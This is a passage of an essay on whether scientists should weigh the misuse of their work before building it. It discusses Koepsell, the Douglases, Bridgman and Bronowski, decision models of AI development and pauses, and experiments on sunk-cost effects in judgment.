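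The philosopher David Koepsell (2009) criticizes the same defense on different grounds. In *On Genies and Bottles*, he describes an "eventual" fallacy, which people commit when they argue that any research is justified now because someone will discover everything sooner or later. He points out that those who want to make a discovery first assume that their own intentions are good and will stay good, that others would do the work if they didn't, and that they can contain whatever they find.

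Koepsell's main example is smallpox. The disease had vanished from nature by 1977, and the virus has no host except humans, so destroying the remaining laboratory stocks would have eliminated it. The United States and the Soviet Union kept theirs, partly because some scientists argued for further research, and the Soviet Union secretly turned the virus into a weapon. In 1999 the two countries holding the stocks again came close to destroying them, and again some scientists objected. American researchers then infected monkeys with enormous doses to test whether an animal could substitute for a human patient in research. Supporters now justify such research by arguing that terrorists might obtain smallpox, a danger that exists only because governments kept the virus. This history also counts against the claim that scientists have no influence, since according to Koepsell the scientists who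 wanted to keep the virus convinced President Clinton.

Koepsell does not reject every appeal to what others may do. He proposes a rough test under which a scientist may investigate something very dangerous only if

L + P > R,

where R is the risk, L is the likelihood that others will discover and use the thing independently, and P is the potential benefit of investigating it now, mainly through protecting the public. He tries it on ice-nine, a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. He sets R at 100, L at 99 and P at 0, since there is no cure, and the research fails the test by a single point. For smallpox he sets R at 90, L at 70 and P at 10, because good vaccines already exist. The total of 80 falls short of 90, so this research fails too.

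Koepsell's scores are guesses, and he is wrong to add them. He concedes that the likelihood (L) of someone else discovering ice-nine rises to 100 over a long enough time. If studying it offered even one point of protection (P), the total would be 101 and the research would pass, although it would save almost nobody. A rival's likely success is a reason to go first only to the extent that going first would help, so L should be multiplied by P. For ice-nine the product is zero however likely the rival discovery is, which supports Koepsell's conclusion better than his own formula does.

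He derives a personal duty of restraint. He thinks that state control of inquiry would be "tricky at best, Orwellian at worst", and that scientists may think about whatever they like. But when knowledge is deadly enough, they should at least refrain from spreading it unless the benefits justify the risk. He would make some education in ethics a condition of public grants, and he would hold scientists liable for catastrophes they caused through recklessness or negligence.

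### The case for dividing moral labor

The best defense of restricted isolationism is that somebody must assess the uses of scientific work, but it doesn't have to be the scientist. Thomas Douglas takes this idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a society's basic institutions are responsible for distributing wealth and opportunity fairly. If those institutions do their job, people can pursue their own ends, "secure in the knowledge that elsewhere in the social system" someone is making the necessary corrections.

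Ordinary morality already contains arrangements of this kind. A lawyer argues for her own client and sets aside the interests of the other side, because the people who run the courts are supposed to make sure that the system usually reaches just verdicts. A doctor does what is best for the patient in front of her, within limits set by institutions that divide beds and money among all patients. A shopkeeper may cut his prices to drive a new competitor out of business, which would be nasty in most other settings. Defenders of capitalism say he may ignore the harm because everybody is better off in a regulated market that lets traders ignore it than in one that doesn't.

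Applied to science, the arrangement would leave researchers free to pursue the truth as hard as they can, within limits set by people whose job is to think about use. Douglas sees three gains in efficiency. Scientists and regulators would not both assess the same projects. Each task would go to those best able to do it: scientists would judge scientific merit, and an agency with scientific, security and ethical expertise would judge use. A central agency could also assess whole kinds of research at once instead of examining every project.

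These gains are moral as well as saving time, since the aim is to catch more misuse with the same effort. The history of the atomic bomb partly supports the point about expertise, since the four physicists on the Scientific Panel were not obviously the right people to ask whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. On this view, a scientist who leaves use to others can care about it as much as anyone, and may believe that those others will judge it better.

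The other arrangements work, however, because somebody else is doing the other job. Heather Douglas makes this point about defense lawyers. Most of us would have a moral obligation to report a past crime we learned about, but a defense lawyer who hears of one from a client does not. The legal system can release her from that obligation because other people have the task of uncovering crime. A scientist who is excused from thinking about misuse also needs someone else to do it, and often there is no such person.

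### What survives of the division

This absence is Thomas Douglas's first objection. The efficiency argument describes an ideal in which everyone plays a part. If regulators do not play theirs, nobody gets the savings or the expert assessments, and it is no longer clear that scientists may confine themselves to their own part. When Douglas wrote in 2014, there were large gaps in oversight. An American biosecurity board advised on publishing risky microbiology, but many other fields had no such body. Research ethics committees examined how scientists treated human subjects, but were generally not asked to consider how others might misuse the results. Research without human subjects usually got no ethical review at all. Most funders did not consider the risk of misuse either, although many asked about benefits.

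Defenders of leaving use to others can answer that an idle regulator should be improved or replaced, and that scientists do not become good judges of use just because nobody else is judging it. Those points are fair, but regulators take years to set up, and until then the choice is between a rough assessment by scientists and none. Even officials who already have the job may not be doing it. The Pentagon, for example, did not think deeply about uses for the hydrogen bomb.

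Douglas's other objection applies even if the regulators do everything they should. He compares two arrangements. In one, scientists never assess use. In the other, regulators make most of the assessments, but scientists make at least a brief one when there is a clear and severe risk that others will use their work in highly undesirable ways. This brief assessment would take little effort, scientists would rarely have to make it, and it could prevent something terrible. He finds it hard to see how the arrangement without it could be more efficient.

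This objection also casts doubt on one of the three gains, since duplicated work can serve as a second check. Suppose that regulators miss one dangerous project in ten, and that scientists making a brief check would also miss one in ten. If their mistakes were independent, only one dangerous project in a hundred would get past both. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because both groups would tend to miss dangers nobody had thought of, but the second check would still catch some of what the first missed.

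Limiting the check to cases of clear and severe risk is difficult, because a scientist cannot know she has such a case unless she has already given some thought to use. The duty must therefore include enough routine attention to notice the rare dangerous project, which is more than Douglas spells out. His suggestion about rough rules would probably cover this, since a researcher can notice that she is making a virus easier to catch without an elaborate inquiry.

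Douglas's account still permits individual scientists and research groups to ignore misuse in most cases, provided that regulators are doing their part. This permission covers a great deal of ordinary work, because most research raises no serious worry about misuse. It is of little use to anyone with a dual-use problem, because such problems arise only when the risk is clear and severe, and the permission no longer applies in those cases. Even then, Douglas asks only for an assessment, after which a scientist may still conclude that she should go ahead.

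### The price of handing responsibility over

Heather Douglas reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary moral judgments about risk. She borrows her definitions of recklessness and negligence from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. People are reckless when they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent when they create one unknowingly but should have known. Someone who burns the brush off a dry field in summer without considering how to control the fire is negligent. If he knows the fire may spread and lights it anyway, he is reckless. Either way, he is to blame if it reaches his neighbor's land, even though he meant no harm.

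She argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent. A profession usually adds to a person's duties and only occasionally removes one, as it does for defense lawyers. It may even be easier to judge what a scientist should have foreseen than what an ordinary citizen should have, because scientists work in close communities and constantly discuss the implications of their work.

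She then describes what it would take to relieve scientists of the duty altogether. They make choices with possible social consequences throughout a project, such as how to adjust a method or classify ambiguous data, and readers of the published paper may never learn of them. An ethics board that approves a plan at the start would therefore not be enough. Somebody else would have to follow the work at every stage and have the authority to change it. Scientists would then have almost no autonomy, so they can keep their freedom to direct their own research only if they accept the responsibility.

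Her two historical examples support less than she wants. Before the first atomic test, Bethe checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and found it impossible. The biologists who met at Asilomar worked out how to contain recombinant DNA. Scientists were the right people to ask in both cases, but they were worrying about accidents rather than deliberate use. An outside agency may well know more than a physicist about whether a government will bomb a city.

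Others have applied the same standard to misuse. *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, a short essay from Upworthy Science, points out that, as with H5N1, locking up a dangerous virus does not secure the published method for making it. It adds that anyone who released such a virus would deserve most of the blame, but the scientists who developed the knowledge might deserve some. National science academies in more than 60 countries have endorsed similar principles, which the InterAcademy Panel, an international network of academies, issued in 2005. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* records that these principles call on scientists to consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work and state that a good conscience does not excuse ignoring misuse.

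Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who had taught Oppenheimer, wanted scientists to have autonomy without responsibility for how society uses their discoveries. Heather Douglas quotes his 1947 essay "Scientists and Social Responsibility" as the purest statement of the traditional view that, in trying to understand nature, "man can dare to accept no handicaps". *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (Jalloh 2024) defends him and sets out his argument more fully. If scientists had an obligation to ensure that society used discoveries well, Bridgman reasoned, society would have a right to demand that they fulfill it and to punish them if they failed. He denied that a free society has any such claim on its members' work. He thought politicians should control the results with the tools they already have, by choosing which research to fund and which industries to regulate.

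Bridgman was right to reject that obligation, because nobody who discovers something can guarantee how the world will use it. But Heather Douglas and Thomas Douglas ask only that scientists think about foreseeable harm and take it into account, and a person can owe that much without being answerable for everything that follows. Bridgman's proposal also takes away some of the scientific freedom he prized, since a politician who funds research according to its likely uses has a large say in what scientists study.

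Jalloh offers a subtler version, in which only the values of science count for a scientist as a scientist. He compares her to a chess player who makes a weak move to teach her opponent. Teaching is not a reason within chess, so the player can't justify the move to herself as good chess. Likewise, social consequences are not scientific reasons for accepting a theory. That seems correct, but it doesn't settle whether a scientist morally ought to consider those consequences. A chess player who smells smoke should leave the board, even though she has no chess reason to. Jalloh accepts that Bridgman's scientist may weigh consequences as a citizen or for her own reasons, so he is defending the independence of scientific judgment more than the right to ignore use.

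Bridgman did weigh consequences. In March 1946, before the American bomb tests at Bikini Atoll, he wrote to Bethe that the argument that the ocean would not explode might turn out to have been weak. He worried less about the explosion, which "would not very much affect a world of dead men", than about the public learning afterwards that scientists had taken the chance and turning against science. He was less sympathetic to guilt about the atomic bomb. "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God," he told *Time* in 1948. "He put the facts there." This defense applies better to the facts of nuclear fission than to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, because Bridgman's own wartime experiments on metals under high pressure had contributed to that bomb's design.

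### Elected governments and unelected experts

A better argument for the division is that nobody gave scientists the authority to decide. Jacob Bronowski, a mathematician who worked for the British government and a well-known broadcaster, made this argument in an address to peace organizations. Bronowski (1956), in *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist*, observed that British voters elect 630 members of Parliament to make policy and do not elect the staff of Harwell, the country's atomic research center. He argued that people who say scientists should not have invented something are asking unelected experts to make a decision that belongs to the nation. He said the one scientist who had taken such a decision upon himself was the spy Klaus Fuchs, and the public did not thank him for following his conscience.

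Oppenheimer also worried about scientists' competence. He did not object to their taking responsibility for the results of their work, but he thought such efforts had achieved little and would achieve little in future. At worst, he said, scientists use talk of responsibility to cover a "corrupt intrusion" into fields where they have neither experience nor knowledge. If a few specialists could block a technology by refusing to work on it, they would hold a power that voters never gave them and could not take back. They might also use it badly, since knowing physics does not give someone good political judgment.

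The danger comes from scientists imposing their decisions on everyone else. A scientist who assesses how her work will be used and declines to take part imposes very little, because the government can hire someone else. Bronowski, the most committed democrat among the defenders of the division, said that scientists have a duty to be conscientious objectors to research they find immoral, and that governments must let them refuse without ruining their careers. Scientists can't decide whether to object without considering what the work is for, so his position requires the use assessment that isolationists want to avoid.

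However, individual refusals can have a combined effect. Bronowski rejected a general strike by scientists, partly because he thought it would never happen and partly because the public had not chosen scientists to form a collective opposition. The H5N1 pause was a small strike. It is easier to defend than a permanent refusal, because the researchers left the question open and a government had time to settle it.

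The argument from authority also applies to scientists who go ahead. Someone who creates a dangerous capability without asking anybody makes a decision for the public, as does someone who suppresses one, and the decision to create it may be harder to reverse. Bronowski's model of correct behavior was Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939, which told an elected leader that an atomic bomb might be possible and left the decision to him. Einstein wrote it nearly six years before anyone had a bomb. If decisions about use belong to the public, the public or its representatives need to hear about a capability early enough to have a say in whether it is built, so this defense of the division of moral labor is an argument against building first.

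The case for leaving use to others also depends on voters knowing what there is to decide. Bronowski thought that scientists of his generation should spend most of their time explaining their work to the public, and that governments had a duty to let them. The Franck Report complained that the American government had allowed nothing of the kind during the war, and Bronowski thought little had improved by 1956. He admitted that British scientists who knew about atomic projects waited for an American journalist to publish something they knew was accurate, so that they could repeat it as the opinion of the *New York Times*.

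## Models of when to deliberate

Bronowski's argument implies that the public should hear about a capability before anyone builds it. This requires someone who can tell them what it will do, and often nobody can. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) calls this problem the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but cannot foresee its effects on society. By the time they discover the bad effects, they may depend on it so heavily that changing it is slow and expensive.

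### Preferring decisions that people can correct

Technologies become hard to change partly because people build other things around them. A city that regrets relying on cars can't simply remove them, because many residents have bought houses they can reach only by car. Collingridge also blamed competition, long lead times and the scale of mature technologies.

Those who recommend building first can cite the dilemma to argue that early deliberation is mostly guesswork, and their opponents can cite it to argue that late deliberation changes little. But building something does not necessarily end the guesswork. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, people discover harm later, when they deploy a technology, scale it up and fit it into social and economic life. The July 1945 test proved that the atomic bomb worked, but it taught people little about arms races,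 which the Franck Report had discussed a month earlier.

Collingridge argued that people who choose technologies usually act under ignorance, without even a reliable list of outcomes to which they could attach probabilities. He therefore did not think better forecasting was the solution. He argued that they should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that the mistake does only small damage that they can soon repair.

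His advice applies differently to the four decisions in a technical project. A company can correct a mistake more easily if it offers an AI model as a service than if it publishes the weights. Completing a capability is easy to correct only if the people who have it can leave it unused and keep it from others. (Some people argue that training a frontier model is harder to reverse than deploying it, in which case Collingridge's caution should start with the training run.)

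Collingridge's rule of keeping decisions open is incomplete. Waiting means giving up the benefits the technology would have brought in the meantime, and the rule does not settle how much of that benefit to give up.

### The value of keeping an option open

Economists had already worked out how to value one kind of flexibility. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers the irreversible development of natural land when nobody yet knows how much the land would be worth if left alone. Claude Henry published a similar idea the same year. Economists call this value quasi-option value, and the OECD defines it as the value of what one learns by putting off an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, the commitment is irreversible, and there is something to learn by waiting.

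Let V be the future net benefit of having developed the land, compared with leaving it wild. The quasi-option value is then

Q = E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0),

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is what a person can expect who learns V before choosing. The second is what a person can expect who has to choose on the average alone.

Suppose that V is equally likely to be +60 or −40. The average is +10, so a person who can't learn more would develop the land at once. A person who can find out V by waiting a year will develop the land only in the good case, and can expect half of 60, or 30. So Q is 30 − 10 = 20, and developing now makes sense only if the extra year of use is worth more than 20. Waiting is valuable even to people who are indifferent to risk, because it lets them avoid the bad case.

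Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences as time passed, whether or not anyone developed the land. If people can learn only by developing, they learn nothing by waiting a year, and Q is zero. They may then have a reason to develop a small part early to find out. The hydrogen bomb was such a case, because only a test could show that it worked.

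Option value can also be an argument for building first. A finished capability is itself an option, because its owners have the right to use it but no obligation to. This argument holds as long as they really can decline to use it, and that condition is important enough to deserve its own number in the model.

### A worked example

Take a project that costs c to build. With probability 1−p it turns out to be beneficial and is worth B. With probability p it turns out to be harmful, and costs society H if anyone uses it. Building reveals which. Let r be the chance that somebody uses the capability even though its builders have found it harmful. The expected value of building first is

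(1−p)B − c − prH.

With illustrative values of p = 0.1, B = 100, c = 10 and H = 2,000, building first is worth 80 − 200r. The project is worth 80 if the owners can always leave a harmful capability alone (r = 0), but loses 120 if somebody is certain to use it (r = 1). It breaks even at r = 0.4. If the possible harm is ten times larger (H = 20,000), building first is worthwhile only if r is below 0.04.

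The chance of harmful use, r, depends on more than the builders' self-control. A government may overrule them, a thief may copy their work, or later managers may need the money. Fermi's first position, in October 1949, was that exploring the hydrogen bomb would leave open whether to use it, which amounts to a claim that r was low. LeBaron's remark that having a weapon always led to new ideas for its use suggests that r was higher. Experiments on how finished work affects judgment are relevant to estimating r, as are cases in which people built a capability and withheld it.

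The example assumes that building reveals the harm and that nothing bad happens until somebody uses the result. Both assumptions favor building first. If people could discover the harm only through use, they would use the harmful version unknowingly, and r would in effect be 1.

Now suppose that people can study the project before building it. The study costs s and catches a share d of the harmful cases, but it also wrongly stops a share f of the good ones. Studying first is worth

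(1−p)(1−f)(B−c) − p(1−d)(c+rH) − s.

Subtracting the value of building first shows that studying first is better when

pd(c+rH) > s + (1−p)f(B−c).

The left side shows the losses the study prevents. The right side shows the cost of the study and the good projects lost to false alarms. With s = 5 and d = 0.5, the best choice depends on r as follows.

| Possible harm (H) | Good projects wrongly stopped (f) | Build first if r is | Study first if r is | Do neither if r is |
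|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | none | below 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.755 | above 0.755 |
| 2,000 | 20% | below 0.207 | 0.207 to 0.593 | above 0.593 |
| 20,000 | none | below 0.0045 | 0.0045 to 0.0755 | above 0.0755 |
| 20,000 | 20% | below 0.0207 | 0.0207 to 0.0593 | above 0.0593 |

A study that misses half of the harmful cases is still worth doing over a wide range, mainly because its fee is low. False alarms reduce its value more than the fee does. At H = 2,000, a study that wrongly stops more than about 44% of good projects is never the best choice, however large r is. A study that catches few harmful cases is also much less useful. If it catches only a tenth of them and raises no false alarms, r has to exceed 0.245 before studying first is the best choice.

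The chance that the project is harmful was 10% throughout the example. So two people can agree about how dangerous a project is and still disagree about whether to build first, because they disagree about r, d and f. Collingridge, who is pessimistic about forecasting, in effect claims that early studies have a low d, a high f or both. Thomas Douglas is more hopeful about d, at least where the route to a weapon is clear. Nobody has measured these quantities for an atomic bomb or an AI model, and they can't be inferred from the example.

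It also measures benefit and harm in the same units, which is questionable when the harm is human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines the case in which faster growth from AI raises the yearly risk of extinction up to some limit. How much risk a planner should tolerate depends largely on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If it loses value fast (a coefficient of risk aversion above one), the planner should tolerate very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. If it loses value slowly, the planner should tolerate much more risk, and the amount rises with the growth AI could bring.

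### How fast to adopt a finished technology

The best-known economic models of AI under uncertain harm assume the technology is already built and solve for how quickly the economy should adopt it.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that there won't be one.

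A sector should adopt, in this model, when

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × L.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if so, η is the chance that the sector would be stuck, and L is the lifetime loss from being stuck. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the gain grows, so sectors adopt one after another, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. Adoption is gradual and usually speeds up toward the end.

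Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the potential damage is large, a faster-improving technology should generally spread more slowly. Its dangers grow along with its abilities, and when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors would be stuck. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

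I would not put much weight on those dates, a critic might say, and the formula shows why.

At the start, the chance that a given sector gets stuck in any one year is only half a percent (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5). But the damage then lasts forever and grows almost as fast as the planner discounts the future. For the most harmful sectors, L is about 336 times a year's output in the slower case and 2,050 times in the faster one. The model also assumes that learning is slow, so 20 years without a disaster lower the probability of disaster from 20% to about 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions and stress how uncertain the parameters are.

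Their finding about private firms depends less on the numbers. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt a technology too early, and the wrong sectors may adopt it first, because a use can be profitable for the firm and terrible for everyone else. The same problem arises if those who make or sell a technology decide on its use.

The most important assumption is that people learn about harms at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only through use. In his two-period model, wider adoption of AI in the first period makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second.

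Suppose that the harm, if it exists, would cost four times the benefit, and that both periods count equally. A planner who expects to learn nothing should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If the planner can learn by doing and can reverse the adoption, it is worth adopting fully at any probability up to 40%, because a bad first period pays for a better decision in the second. (In the draft, the general formula for this limit has a minus sign where the derivation gives a plus, but the conclusion survives the correction.)

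Gans compares each case with one in which nobody learns anything. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt even without learning, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How people learn about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; some pessimists adopt faster |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

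The case for going slowly is strongest when adoption is hard to reverse and laboratory tests can find the harm. Gans thinks these tests work well for drugs and building materials but less well when the effects depend on how people respond. For example, a chatbot might discourage students at first but help them learn later, and a short trial would detect only the discouragement.

These two models do not apply directly to building. What a company can learn by testing an AI system before release is a reason to delay adoption, but the company has to train the system before it can test it. An argument for slow adoption is therefore compatible with fast development, unless the finished system is dangerous before anyone adopts it.

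### Limits on development

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for both kinds of learning at once. In their model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, either by deploying it or by developing it further, and can never scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale at each date and is revised as evidence comes in. The firm is free to choose any scale below the cap.

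The speed limit works because the firm is more eager for the technology than society is. Such a firm will hold back voluntarily only if it has learned something worrying or expects to learn something useful soon, and in either case society would want it to hold back too. The regulator therefore needs to restrain the firm only when it goes too fast. The limit also remains worth enforcing later, so the regulator does not have to commit to it in advance.

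On this account, deliberation continues throughout development instead of coming entirely before or after it, and each restriction keeps open the option of stopping later. But the theorem does not determine how high the cap should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave both that question and the question of who should answer it to democratic debate. They also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because developers kept scaling up without causing significant harm and people learned a great deal. That is some evidence for learning by doing, although the risk may still have been a bad one to take.

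Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the development of frontier AI more directly. A company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. The danger comes both from operating the current model and from advancing to a stronger one, and safety knowledge reduces both. If the company stops advancing for a month and then resumes the same path, the month saves

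mA − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of operating the current model while waiting. A pause is worth most early on, when the current model is fairly safe and nearly all of the danger lies ahead. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only prolongs the exposure.

Gan takes his main numbers from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as a scenario rather than as estimates. In the scenario, going at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, reduces that chance to 15%.

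The scenario also directly tests the idea that people should build further before they stop to think. Stronger models might make safety research more productive, which would favor a later pause. Gan finds that it is still best to pause at the start even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as models change, it is better to wait about nine months, but this lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30% with a pause at the start to 27%. Waiting makes a noticeable difference only if both conditions hold.

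In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom reaches a conclusion much closer to building first. He separates the time it takes to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) from any pause between having it and deploying it widely. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. He assumes that safety work goes fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help them.

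In Bostrom's model, delay is harmful because people die while they wait. He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that successful AI would extend this to 1,400. If the only options are to launch now or never, and x is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years whenever (1−x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. This counts only people who already exist and treats all years as equally good. Later versions adjust for quality of life, but he leaves future generations for other work. Including them could change the answer greatly, since he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower the risk of extinction.

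Gan and Bostrom disagree mainly about when the danger arises. In Gan's model, it builds up while the company develops and operates each stronger system, so a pause just before the end comes too late to prevent much of it. In Bostrom's main models, the AI catastrophe can happen only at launch, and a finished system that nobody has deployed does no harm while researchers study it. Bostrom also lets the length of the pause vary and counts the deaths it causes, whereas Gan's comparison of dates fixes the pause at a year.

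In Bostrom's model, too, some uncertainty about the system remains after it is built. When he adds safety tests, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes any single test four times out of five. Repeated tests can identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. He adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their plans in response to the results. In the worked example's terms, his plan to build quickly and pause afterwards needs a low r.

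Pauses can also backfire, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways. Work may move to less careful developers or into secret military programs, and a temporary halt may become a permanent ban. If people pause too early and decide that the pause was pointless, they may refuse to pause again when it would help.

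## Experiments on how work already done affects later judgment

Bostrom's plan to build quickly and then pause works only if people will still change course once they have the finished system. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem by testing whether people judge a project differently after they have put money or work into it. On average, people become more willing to continue, and in one set of experiments they also became more willing to call a harmful act morally acceptable.

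### A plane that a rival has beaten

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can get back. Economists advise people to ignore sunk costs, because a decision can change only what happens next. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether people follow this advice, mostly by giving short written cases to college students in Ohio and Oregon. Each student answered only one question.

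In the best-known case, Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine being president of an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that conventional radar can't detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm started selling such a plane, which was faster and far more economical. The students decided whether to spend the last 10% of the funds. Other students read that the rival's plane was already on sale when an employee proposed spending the company's last $1 million of research money on a new project of the same kind. Arkes and Blumer also tried a more expensive new project, and then a version in which the company was called Acme Airlines and was not the reader's own.

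| Whose company | Project | Would spend the money |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's | $10 million plane, 90% complete | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| The reader's | New $1 million plane | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| The reader's | New $10 million plane | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Acme Airlines | $10 million plane, 90% complete | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Acme Airlines | New $1 million plane | 2 of 37 (5%) |

Part of the gap may be sensible. Finishing a project usually costs less than doing all of it, so a project that was not worth starting can be worth finishing. If a plane will earn $5 million and cost $10 million to develop, a company should not start on it, but one that has already spent $9 million should spend the last million.

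Arkes and Blumer kept the remaining cost at $1 million in the first two versions, which deals with some of this. They added the third version in case students thought a $1 million plane would be shoddy. But only the first group could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million. A student who ignored sunk costs could have chosen to finish that plane while rejecting both new projects. A fairer comparison would offer the company somebody else's abandoned, nearly finished plane for free.

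Students who had already invested in the plane were also more optimistic about it, putting its chance of financial success at 41% on average, against 34% among those considering a new project. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led people to keep spending or was a way to justify a choice they had already made.

The Acme version bears on the division of moral labor because people who did not build something have no past spending of their own to defend. Fewer outsiders than imaginary presidents wanted to finish the plane, but fewer also wanted to start one. The sunk cost affected both groups about equally, multiplying the odds of a yes by about 29 among the presidents and about 31 among the outsiders. Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion about personal involvement, since it made no difference in another of their experiments. On this evidence, handing the decision to someone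 else somewhat reduces support for the project but does not reduce the influence of past spending.

Some people deliberately exploit the influence of work already done on later judgment. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who said in 1981 that the trick was to get new plants under construction without the anti-nuclear movement knowing. By the time opponents challenged a plant's license, the industry would have built so much of it that "no one in their right mind will stop us".

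### Money spent and closeness to completion

The students who wanted to finish the plane had spent most of the budget, but they had also completed most of the work. A 1990 experiment by Garland has the same problem. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) reports Garland's finding that people's willingness to keep funding a project rose linearly with the share of the budget already spent. A larger share spent normally means less work remains, so either the money spent or the work remaining could explain the result.

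In 1993 Conlon and Garland used a research and development project to compare the two explanations, and found that progress seemed to matter more than money. They repeated the work in *Too Close to Quit* (1998) with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. Closeness to completion strongly affected whether participants intended to invest, and they showed no sign of the typical sunk-cost effect.

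People who intend to build first and argue later often assume that they could still stop if something alarming came up on the way. These experiments suggest that people become less willing to stop as they near the end, however much they have spent. A team could therefore reconsider fairly freely in the middle of an expensive project, yet find a cheap one hard to abandon in its last week. Under the norm, the debate comes only after that week. Some of the reluctance to stop is sensible, since finishing costs less by then, but the lower remaining cost is no reason to worry less about misuse.

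Three studies in *The Consequences of Completion* found a link between how close a project was to completion and decision makers' willingness to conceal negative information about it. That is a problem when some people build a technology and others decide whether to use it, because those deciding depend on the builders for much of what they know.

### Using what has already been paid for

Roth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of choice. In a progress decision, people must spend more money before they get anything, as with the unfinished plane. In a utilization decision, they have already paid and must choose whether or how much to use what they bought. A debate that starts once a technology works is mostly about utilization, so experiments on utilization decisions are more relevant to the norm.

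Roth and colleagues combined results from 100 samples in research published between 1976 and 2013. They measured the sunk-cost effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group vary. The overall effect was 0.50. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the larger sunk cost would lean further toward the project about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

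The effect was 0.58 for utilization decisions and 0.44 for progress decisions, a difference that could be due to chance. The second figure probably also reflects closeness to completion, because Roth and colleagues had to use whatever overall effect each experiment reported. Results varied widely between experiments. Familiarity with economics did not significantly reduce the effect in either kind of decision, but the effect on progress decisions was weaker outside student samples.

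Arkes and Blumer ran one of the few experiments with real money on utilization decisions, which are about whether to use something already paid for. They randomly charged buyers of season tickets at a university theater the full price of $15, or a discounted $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 in both discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. Roth and colleagues also found, more widely, that the effect of past spending on utilization decisions weakened as time passed after the payment. In progress decisions, which are about whether to continue a project, the effect was stronger after a long delay.

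If this holds for technology, people would judge a finished capability more freely after a pause, which would support the second half of Bostrom's plan. But theater tickets are weak evidence for this, and the effect does not always appear even at the start. Roth and colleagues cite a large field experiment in Zambia in which the price households paid for a water purification product did not detectably affect how much they used.

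### Harm that people have already started to do

Most of these experiments concern wasted money. In *Wronging past rights*, Meyers, Białek and colleagues (2019) tested whether sunk costs also change moral judgment. American adults recruited online imagined developing a cure for a painful but treatable disease. Finishing it would mean killing 100 laboratory monkeys, and another firm had just released a cheaper and more effective cure. Some participants read that they had already killed 900 of a planned 1,000 monkeys. Others read that the project needed only 100 and that they had not yet killed any. In a parallel case, a government engineer could bulldoze 100 families' homes for a highway that a better project had made unnecessary. The engineer had already bulldozed either 900 other homes or none.

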